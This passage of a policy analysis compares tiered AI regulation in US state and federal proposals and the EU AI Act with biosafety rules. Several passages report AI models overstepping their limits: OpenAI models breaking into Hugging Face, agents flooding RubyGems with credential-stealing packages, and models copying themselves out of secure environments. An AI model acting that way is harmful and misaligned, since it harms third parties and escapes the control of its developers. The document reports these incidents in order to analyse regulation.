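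Capability tests come closest to measuring a model's danger, but developers cannot run them before training, and the tests are open to dispute, as METR's disagreements with Anthropic over evidence show. The department must also favour early, verifiable definitions in its review, which makes capability tests less suitable as a first filter. The law uses them at a second stage, where large developers set capability thresholds for their frontier models, but a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations never reaches that stage.

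One way around this would be to require large developers to test every significant new model, however little computing power it used, and to require the full safeguards only for models found to have dangerous abilities. This would mean more testing of models that turn out to be harmless, but large developers can best afford it.

New York's office will first recommend updates to its law in a report due from January 2028, and Illinois's agency will do so by January 2029. If California changes its definitions first, developers will face different definitions in different states, perhaps for years. Reason Foundation warns against this and wants states to align their definitions with common national and international standards. Correcting the 10^26 threshold also becomes harder for any one state as more states copy it.

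## Proposals for a separate US regime for frontier AI

Congress could spare developers from diverging state definitions by passing one federal law on frontier AI. Several 2026 proposals would do this, but each draws the boundary of the special regime differently. Google would separate the most capable models from all others. A draft bill from June separates two stages in a model's life, and a July bill sorts companies by how much they spend.

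### Google's industry-funded regulator

In its June paper, Google proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, a private body that AI companies would fund and a federal agency would supervise. One of its models is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces binding rules for US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The FARO's board would include both independent directors and industry representatives.

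The main attraction of a private body is staffing, because it could pay market salaries and its employees could hold the security clearances needed to see classified information about weapons. Federal biosafety has struggled with staff expertise. According to one former official, reform of the select agent rules stalled partly because inspectors doubted that they had the expertise to assess risk. The drawback is that the companies would fund their own regulator and sit on its board. University biosafety committees have a similar conflict of interest, but NIH can overrule them on some decisions and has no stake in the research institution.

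A company would join the FARO once it had developed a frontier model. Google accepts 10^26 operations as an initial threshold for frontier models, although it thinks a count of operations alone covers some models it shouldn't and misses some it should. It wants the FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to promptly replace the count with a test of whether a model can meaningfully facilitate cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This test would cover a dangerous model trained with little computing, but only if somebody tested the model, and the paper does not explain how the FARO would find such a model at a company that was not yet a member. The test also leaves out the risk of a model evading its developer's control, which counts as a catastrophic risk under the state laws.

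Each member would publish a safety framework and, before releasing a materially new model, attest that it had followed the framework. Independent auditors would check once a year, at first only whether the company had kept to its own framework and later, once technical standards existed, whether its models met them. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, the company could fix problems before the report became final, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence. Illinois, by contrast, will give auditors unredacted documents and the public a redacted report.

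Google favours confidentiality because disclosure could expose intellectual property or let someone exploit the findings. Those are good reasons to withhold the details of a weakness, but not to withhold whether a company passed. A more basic limit is that the early audits would check only whether a company followed its own rules. Such an audit would have passed the Dugway anthrax laboratory if, as the Pentagon's first review concluded, its staff had followed deficient protocols.

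### The rules Google supports for everyday AI

For less capable AI, Google argues that the federal government needs no new regimes "that duplicate or conflict with existing law". It says that anything illegal without AI is already illegal with it, and that regulators should judge what a system produces rather than how a company built it.

The same paper proposes several new federal rules. Chatbots would have to remind users that they are not talking to a person, and platforms would have to filter out sexual or romantic content for children, avoid promoting emotional dependency and drop game-like rewards that encourage unhealthy use. When a user raised suicide or self-harm, the chatbot would have to pause and show crisis resources. Generative AI services would have to add watermarks and tamper-resistant records of origin to their output.

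Google opposes a general regulator for everyday AI but supports specific mandates where a harm has already caused public concern. Its list of federal priorities covers jobs, children, energy, privacy, information integrity and creative work. It leaves out large-scale fraud, as well as cybercrime with models below the frontier. Criminal law covers both, but the paper proposes nothing to help prosecutors keep up with them. The list also includes some of Google's own commercial interests, such as keeping fair use protection for training on public web data.

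### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Like the state laws, it would require frameworks, model reports and incident reports. It would also have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, license auditors to examine each large developer every six months and judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The draft defines safeguards as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with a current appropriation of $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*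 (2026).

In return, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Development means what a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting training objectives, training, fine-tuning and testing. States would keep laws of general application, common-law claims such as product liability, and rules on how companies offer and use AI. The bar is much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. The federal audit rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

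Trahan's office expects federal versions to replace the three state frontier laws. It also expects the draft to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires watermarks. NIST would write voluntary watermarking standards instead, so Google supports stricter watermarking rules than those in the draft.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks more state laws would be blocked. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) names a Texas law against developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material, a Colorado law that replaced an earlier one on algorithmic bias, and some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, not just at its wording. The Supreme Court took this approach in *National Meat Association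 v. Harris*, when it struck down a California restriction on meat sales because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do.

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply on the Substack newsletter Out of Control, objects that Bullock overlooks the word "model". Building any application that uses a model counts as AI development, but the draft concerns only model development, a much smaller category. This is a fair point about laws on particular uses, such as automated decisions about employees, but it does not help a state law that requires a company to change the model itself.

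### A chatbot law that requires retraining

Suppose a state passes a law that companion chatbots must show a crisis line when a user mentions suicide and must not encourage users to become emotionally dependent on them.

A company can obey the first rule with separate software that scans messages and displays a phone number. This doesn't change the model, so the rule concerns a product in use and would survive. Emotional dependence is harder to filter because it can grow over weeks of messages that each look harmless. The company would probably have to fine-tune the model and test it before release. Both steps are "development" under the draft, even though the state's law doesn't mention training.

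If a court looked at the practical effect, the second rule would be invalid whenever retraining was the only realistic way to comply. Its validity would then depend on engineering, because if someone invented a filter that reliably detected growing dependence, the same text would become a rule about deployment.

Updates make the boundary even less clear. In April 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering when the product was already in wide use. Under the draft's definition, that update could count either as developing a new model or as an activity after the old one was deployed.

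The company that runs a chatbot often did not train the underlying model. A start-up that rents a model can add a filter but usually cannot retrain the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that developers do the core safety work, so states limited to regulating deployment would regulate the companies least able to fix problems. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the centre-right American Action Forum, also questions where development ends. Users could still sue the developer, but usually only after they had been injured.

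Google's own proposal that platforms should not promote emotional dependency would probably also require retraining. Google avoids the legal difficulty by proposing a federal rule, but its distinction between regulating outputs and regulating how companies build AI still fails when a rule on outputs requires retraining.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, introduced a shorter bill drawn from the draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, puts developers into three tiers:

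| Tier | Who is in it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly compliance audit |
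| Very large | Frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Keep a licensed auditor who judges whether safeguards are adequate |

Sorting companies instead of models has advantages. A company's spending is easier to check than a model's abilities because it appears in the company's accounts, and it includes research that no single training run would reveal. Because the bill counts affiliates, a company could not drop a tier by moving work to a subsidiary. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, argues in a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte that tying coverage to investment keeps the rules from applying to start-ups.

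But the size tests apply only to companies that have passed the compute test. A company could spend $10 billion and stay outside all three tiers if it kept every model below 10^26 operations. Anthropic would be covered if it has trained at least one model above that threshold, but its framework would not have to include the models below it, which made up most of its 2026 releases.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new Commerce Department official raise the thresholds but not lower them. An official who concluded that dangerous models had become cheaper to train would have to ask Congress for an amendment to lower them.

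The bill's strongest provision would give the commerce secretary power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not evade it through distillation. The nearest equivalent in biosafety is the select agent program's power to suspend a laboratory's registration.

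These orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors had a recent example of a restriction imposed by other means. On June 12, Bullock recounts, the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Export control law was not written for AI models, and Anthropic had no hearing. Under the bill, the company could have demanded a hearing and then gone to court. An official might still be able to avoid this procedure by citing another ground, such as trade policy.

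The bill also changes what counts as a catastrophe. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons for which a model's expert help counts even if humans direct the attack. An attack in which criminals used a frontier model to build a cyber weapon and did $5 billion in damage could therefore meet the definition, though it probably would not under the state laws. The theft of a model's weights would be reportable even if nobody had been hurt. However, the bill restores the "single incident" condition that the June draft had dropped.

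### What states could still do

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. It would not freeze state laws on AI development in general. It expressly preserves state laws that protect minors, and most chatbot rules would be outside the three areas anyway. The table gives the likely result for three possible state rules.

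| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots must show a crisis line | Survives | Survives |
| Chatbots must not foster emotional dependence, which takes retraining | Probably blocked for three years | Survives |
| Developers must report serious self-harm by users to the state | Probably survives, as a rule about use | Could be blocked, except where it protects minors |

The last row results from the bill's loose wording. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the blocked area as frontier AI incident reporting. But the bill's text covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and its examples, though serious, do not clearly limit it to catastrophes. A state might therefore be unable to require developers to report a wave of AI-assisted fraud, even though no federal rule required it either.

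The restriction also protects companies that the bill does not regulate, because it covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, whatever its size. If California passed the further law on smaller developers that its legislators have foreseen, the FRONTIER Act would stop it from requiring those developers to disclose their safety practices, submit to audits or report incidents. Unlike the June draft's preemption, this restriction has no expiry date. Congress could fix both problems by limiting the restriction to companies and incidents that the federal rules cover.

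### Liability and pacing

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, offers states a different approach. Under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill, frontier developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. Harm would qualify if it involved any of the following:

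- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

Deaths and injuries could come from one event or accumulate over 12 months from a single developer's models. Property damage would also accumulate over 12 months. This avoids having to decide what a "single incident" is. A string of hospital break-ins that together did $2 billion in damage would count here, though it might escape the state laws. The disruption to hospitals might qualify by itself.

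The model bill also uses compute as a criterion more sensibly than the FRONTIER Act does. A company meets the 10^26 test if any of its past training runs used that much compute, while the model that causes the harm has to meet only a capability test. The bill would therefore cover a dangerous model that a large developer trained with little compute.

The boundary is still abrupt, because the families of 100 victims would not have to prove fault, while the families of 99 would have to rely on ordinary law unless another condition applied. The bill leaves that law in place, so nobody would be worse off, but it does nothing for mid-tier harm. The bill would also conflict with the June draft if a court decided that classifying frontier model development as an "abnormally dangerous activity" amounted to regulating it.

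Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more concerned with the speed of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. This rule would apply to a company's internal use of a model, before customers have access. Amodei opposes a general pause.

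David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term that usually means companies bending regulation to serve themselves, according to a December report by Axios. Large developers do have a stake in the rules, and rules that cost every company the same would hurt small competitors most. But Amodei's plan is aimed at frontier companies, including his own, and a compulsory wait would slow whichever company was ahead. The charge fits Google's plan better, because the industry would fund the regulator and sit on its board, and the public would not see the audit reports.

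### Federal expertise against state protections

Bullock makes one of the strongest cases for a federal regime, although he thinks the June draft would do more harm than good as written. Illinois's audit law lets developers choose and pay their auditors but gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules. He expects auditors to compete for clients by being undemanding. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and revoke licences. It could also improve the frameworks developers publish. In Bullock's account, Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones document, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

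Federal agencies hold the classified knowledge needed to judge weapons risks, which strengthens the national security case. Bullock also argues that the expertise to regulate AI takes so long to build that the work can't wait for an emergency. All this depends on the agency wanting to do the job, and Bullock notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

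The sponsors also promise developers a single national standard. This would help developers little for now, because the three state laws share most of their definitions and duties, but it would help more if the states began to amend their laws separately.

The June draft would affect states mainly by blocking laws they have not written yet. Bullock expects that, without the draft, worsening risks would lead states to pass stricter laws between 2027 and 2029. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a modest federal law could remain in place long after it was out of date. Bullock would accept a deal in which Congress replaced state rules on catastrophic risk with stronger federal ones and left other state laws alone. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to that than the June draft did, apart from its loose wording on incidents and small developers.

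The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for data.

None of these proposals had become federal law by early December 2026. The Great American AI Act never went beyond a discussion draft, but its frontier provisions were revised and introduced as the FRONTIER Act. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on that bill since its referral to two House committees in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1.

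## The EU AI Act, which has a middle tier

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, has special rules for the most capable AI models. It also sets duties in advance for uses that could do serious harm short of a catastrophe, such as screening job applicants. The three US state laws on frontier AI have no such middle tier, and neither does the FRONTIER Act.

Most of the middle tier's duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest, although its rules for the most capable models have applied since August 2025.

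### Classes for uses and a class for models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021 and sorted AI systems by their use. The table follows the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

| Class | Example | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent | Nobody may sell or use them |
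| High-risk | Software that screens job applicants | The provider must meet detailed requirements |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots and deepfakes | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal or no risk | Spam filters | Almost nothing |

ChatGPT, released in late 2022, fitted this scheme badly because people could use it for almost anything. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, with stricter duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model above a compute threshold of 10^25 operations poses such a risk, though the developer can try to rebut this.

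Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one of the code's commitments, which is to decide who in the company oversees, owns and monitors risk and who provides assurance, and to give those people enough money, staff and computing power.

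One product can fall under both schemes. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sells a chatbot based on it. The company has systemic-risk duties for the model and transparency duties for the chatbot. If it markets the chatbot as useful for any task, the chatbot may be high-risk too. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A line in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted those uses.

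The Commission's AI Office would usually supervise both the model and the chatbot, because the same company made them. A start-up that builds a hiring tool on a rented model would answer to a national authority instead. Such a start-up usually cannot retrain the model, so the EU requires the model's supplier to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the start-up needs to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added fines for suppliers that do not.

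### How a system becomes high-risk

Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift or a toy, or is itself such a product. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is on the Act's list of uses in areas including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, migration and justice.

The provider defines the intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A fraudster's use of a writing assistant is misuse, so it does not make the assistant high-risk. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses itself, subject to conditions and to objections from Parliament or the member states' governments. California's technology department can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

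A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk class. The law firm Cuatrecasas sets out four conditions, any one of which is enough. The system must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already done
- detect patterns in decisions without replacing human judgement
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

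The exemption is not available for a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, much as US researchers now attest that their own projects are not dangerous. Before selling a system, they must write down their reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see that reasoning.

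The July amendment kept the registration requirement, which its recitals call "crucial" for public accountability, but shortened the entry. Providers no longer have to give a summary of their grounds or list the countries where they sell the system. The public will be able to see which condition a provider relied on, but not why the provider thought it applied.

### The exemption applied to a recruitment tool

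Suppose a company sells hiring software with five functions. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as law firms have summarised them, the results would probably be:

| Function | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turns CVs into a standard table of qualifications and dates | Exempt | Restructuring data is a narrow procedural task |
| Corrects the grammar in an interviewer's finished notes | Exempt | It improves work that a person has already done |
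| Warns a manager that a recruiter's decisions have drifted from past practice | Doubtful | It detects patterns in decisions, but may also evaluate the recruiter |
| Scores applicants for a recruiter to consider | High-risk | It evaluates individuals |
| Chooses who sees a job advertisement | High-risk | Targeted job advertising is a listed use |

The recruiter's final say over the scores makes no difference, because human involvement does not change what the software is for. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* concludes that the profiling rule excludes a substantial share of human resources software from the exemption.

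The company could gain little by splitting the software into pieces and claiming the exemption for each. If the table of qualifications feeds the scoring function, the two together influence a decision about a person, and both lose the exemption. According to the law firm Freshfields, only genuinely separable components can stay outside the high-risk class.

An employer might instead paste CVs into a general chatbot whose provider has clearly excluded hiring as a use. The employer would then have changed the system's intended purpose and could become subject to the provider's duties. A small employer is unlikely to know this, and the regulator is unlikely to discover that the chatbot is being used this way.

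The guidelines are only a draft and will not bind the courts even when final. They were due by February 2, 2026, but appeared in May (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*).

### Will providers overuse the exemption?

There are no figures yet, because providers do not have to register until the high-risk rules apply. The concern is that a provider judges its own product, saves a lot of money if it decides the exemption applies, and has to show its reasoning only if an authority asks. Among the listed uses, the Act requires outside assessment before sale only for some biometric systems, so no independent body would routinely check an exemption claim for hiring software in advance.

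There are also reasons to expect restraint from providers. The Commission insists on a narrow reading of the conditions, regulators can use registrations to see which providers to question, and authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

A provider can attract less attention by describing its product so that no listed use appears in the intended purpose than by claiming the exemption, because it then needs neither a written assessment nor a database entry. To prevent this, the Commission's draft would have regulators consider a product's whole presentation, but they would have to find the product first. This is probably a more serious weakness than overuse of the exemption, which would at least leave a record.

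### What the middle tier costs and why it is late

A high-risk system needs risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, human oversight and monitoring after sale. The Commission estimates the extra cost at €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). The Korean journalist Song Tae-seop (2026) reports an estimate of about €29,300 a year for each system. Both figures are secondhand, but they give an idea of the scale. Costs of this size would matter little to a large software company but might force a start-up with one product to hire one fewer person.

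The EU relies on technical standards to define what "suitable" data or adequate documentation means in practice, and a company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to produce these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Many countries were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

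In late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for listed uses as part of a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus. The AI part of the package took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before those duties would have started.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models, including systemic risk | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
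| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| New prohibitions on sexual images | None | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk: listed uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk: products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

A grace period extends the effect of the delay beyond 16 months. If a provider puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027, it can keep selling that tool without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. Software changes often, so many providers will lose this protection eventually, but companies benefit from releasing products before the deadline and then leaving them alone.

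The systemic-risk duties started 28 months before the duties for listed high-risk uses will start, even though no official standards exist for general-purpose models and the Commission has not asked for any. The Commission instead points developers to the code of practice, which does not carry the same legal presumption as official standards. This was workable because only a few companies train such models, and most have large legal and safety teams. The high-risk rules, by contrast, have to make sense to companies in many unrelated industries and to regulators in 27 countries.

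So until December 2027 the EU has something close to a two-track system. The most capable models have their own rules, while hiring tools are mostly subject to existing employment, discrimination and data protection law.

### The duty to report serious incidents

The Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that legislators wrote the definition of "serious incident" for AI systems and never adapted it when they added the chapter on models. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

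- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough to meet the definition, far below California's threshold for catastrophic risk. But the definition fits cyberattacks poorly. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they injured nobody, and Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI had nothing to report.

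The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that count "serious cybersecurity breaches", including the theft of a model's weights, as serious incidents. The code of practice does the same. LawAI argues that this category also covers attacks by a model, since the guidelines mention models that copy themselves out of a secure environment. LawAI considers the Commission's reading persuasive, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court.

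A second problem is that the Act mainly applies to models on the EU market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on July 9 while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement is the more natural trigger for a report, and that the report would then also have to cover the internal model. An attack by internal models alone might not be reportable.

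OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The EU did learn of it, but partly because the company chose to report it.

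LawAI wants the AI Office to state clearly that the reporting duty covers attacks by models and near misses that reveal a materially higher systemic risk. It also suggests extending the duty to internal models that have a substantial effect in the EU, and shielding companies from penalties when they report, as aviation regulators do. Clearer guidelines would be the quickest of these changes, though a company could still challenge them in court.

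### Is the middle tier worth having?

Wang, Selbst and colleagues argue for regulating uses instead of models in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026). Tools that screen job applicants, borrowers and tenants raise similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability, so one set of requirements can address them all. General-purpose models have no shared purpose, so regulators are left with technical measures such as compute, which are weak indicators of particular harms. They argue that the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

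This argument supports the EU's decision to classify uses, but not necessarily its decision to create a separate tier. A legislature could also act on it by strengthening employment and credit law. A tier has the advantage of applying before anyone is harmed. Applicants rejected by software rarely learn why, so few will sue, even if the same flawed tool has rejected thousands of others.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the July changes largely cosmetic and thinks the EU has only given itself more time. The amendment's recitals support part of her criticism, acknowledging that compliance was more burdensome than expected and that the old definition of a safety component risked making systems high-risk without good reason. The new definition excludes features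 that only add convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger someone.

But legislators did not remove any listed use. They attributed the delay to missing standards and authorities, which shows that the EU was unprepared, not that hiring software is low-risk. Raposo's broader claim and the claim that the rules protect people will both be hard to test until the rules apply.

The EU has moved faster when it could ban something outright. The July amendment prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers both tools designed for this purpose and general image generators that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. It applies from December 2, 2026, a year before the duties for listed high-risk uses. Hardly anyone defends these products, but banning hiring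 software would also ban tools that employers have good reasons to use.

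## How tier boundaries fail, and which failures carry over to AI

Most of the older systems have failed at a tier boundary at least once, but the EU's middle tier is too new to have a track record. The table compares nine systems from biosafety and AI.

| System | Trigger | Who classifies | What is outside | How the boundary failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels | Risk assessment of the microbe and the work | Investigator, then the institution's committee | Laboratories that ignore the manual | Informal levels such as BSL-2+ vary between laboratories | More emphasis on risk assessment in 2020 |
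| NIH guidelines | Recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Investigator, then the committee | Most natural microbes, and institutions without NIH money | They cover a harmless modified bacterium but may miss a dangerous natural one | A 2026 draft that sorts work by hazard |
| Select agent list | Named agents and toxins | Government | Unlisted microbes and killed samples | An Army laboratory shipped live anthrax as dead | Rules on inactivation from 2017 |
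| 2012 dual-use policy | 15 agents and seven effects | Funder, later the institution | Other agents and most private work | It left out horsepox | A 2017 framework without a list |
| 2017 framework | Likely spread and severity in people | NIH staff | Work without health department money | Its panel had reviewed three projects by early 2023 | A broader test in 2024, withdrawn a year later |
| 2025 order and 2026 policy | Seven effects and significant consequences | Investigator and institution | Most privately funded work | The order held up tuberculosis research | A board for doubtful projects |
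| Company risk thresholds | A model's tested abilities | The company | Companies with no framework | Anthropic rewrote its rules as its models neared the thresholds | Some outside review |
| State frontier laws | More than 10^26 operations | The developer, from its own figures | Models below the threshold | Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models below it | A yearly review, first due by January 2027 |
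| EU high-risk class | Listed uses | The provider | General chatbots that users put to a listed use | Too early to tell | None yet |

Officials mostly repaired these systems by rewriting the trigger. They seldom took the decision away from the people who do, fund or sell the work, even though several of the disputes were about those people's judgement.

### Lists and definitions

A list covers only the hazards its writers had in mind. Horsepox was not on any US list when scientists made it from synthetic DNA. The closest AI counterpart is the EU's list of high-risk uses, which the Commission drafted before ChatGPT existed.

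The problem of outdated lists carries over only partly to AI. The US state laws identify models by the number of computing operations used to train them, so no official has to add each new model to a list. But the laws also list the harms they cover, and those lists can go out of date. The state definitions omit cyberattacks that criminals direct, however large, even though hacking has become one of the abilities that worry AI companies most.

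Definitions that require several conditions at once are a strong parallel between biosafety and AI regulation. The 2017 framework covered only viruses likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Each condition gives reviewers another chance to miss a project that should be covered. If they recognised each of three conditions 80% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would catch only about half of the projects that met all three.

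California's definitions of catastrophic risk and of a reportable incident also require several conditions to be met at once, which is largely why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in to the state. In both fields, drafters added conditions to exempt ordinary work, but these also excluded serious cases that met all but one.

### Who classifies, and who is covered

NIAID decided that the hybrid coronaviruses in the Wuhan grant were outside the funding pause, and Boston University decided that its own hybrid needed no federal review. AI companies make similar decisions about their own models, so the comparison is strong. The problem may be worse in AI because the companies, unlike NIAID, sell what they are assessing.

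The companies' tests are also becoming harder to check. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that by April 2026 Anthropic's policy no longer specified in advance which results would show that a model had crossed a weapons threshold. Instead, Anthropic had to make "a compelling argument" that the model did not significantly increase the risk. NIAID's condition on the Wuhan grant was crude, but anyone with the data could check whether a hybrid had grown ten times as well as its parent.

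Companies know their models better than any outsider, but METR's new access to Anthropic shows that outsiders can check at least some of their judgements. California is trying to make such checks routine. Governor Newsom has signed one law that sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. In November the governor's office published recommendations that go further. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing from training through deployment, and officials could order a shutdown in an emergency. If legislators adopt these recommendations, they will take more of the decision away from insiders than any of the biosafety repairs did.

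Biosafety rules cover only some laboratories, and this problem carries over to AI only in part. Whether the rules apply usually depends on who funds the laboratory, which is why the private laboratory in Reedley was outside most federal rules. In 2007, according to GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, no federal agency was responsible for tracking BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. The state AI laws apply to private companies regardless of who funds them, so the funding gap does not carry over, but they exclude some developers based on computing power and revenue.

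That gap matters less while only a few rich companies can build the most capable models. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that this will not last, because each increase in scale brings a smaller improvement than the one before, which lets developers with little money catch up. The argument depends on a theoretical model, and the paper stresses how fast the field changes.

AI companies could also help close biosafety's own gap. GovAI proposes requiring a biosafety certificate to use AI models with high-risk biological abilities. The Reedley laboratory had no grant to lose, but a similar operator might want access to such a model and, under this rule, would need a certificate.

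### Material declared safe

Dugway's anthrax left the strictest tier because the laboratory that made it declared it dead. According to GAO, 88 of the 194 laboratories that received live spores got them directly from Dugway and 106 got them from another recipient, so most were relying on a secondhand declaration.

The closest AI counterpart is a company's decision that a powerful model is safe to release because its safeguards work. Anthropic sells Fable to the public on that basis, and it later disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers' coverage. The cases differ in two ways. An independent laboratory could have tested Dugway's spores by trying to grow them, whereas no single test shows that a model's safeguards will hold. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can fix a faulty safeguard for every customer at once, while the Army had to trace every shipment. A company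 that publishes a model's weights loses that advantage and still has no decisive test.

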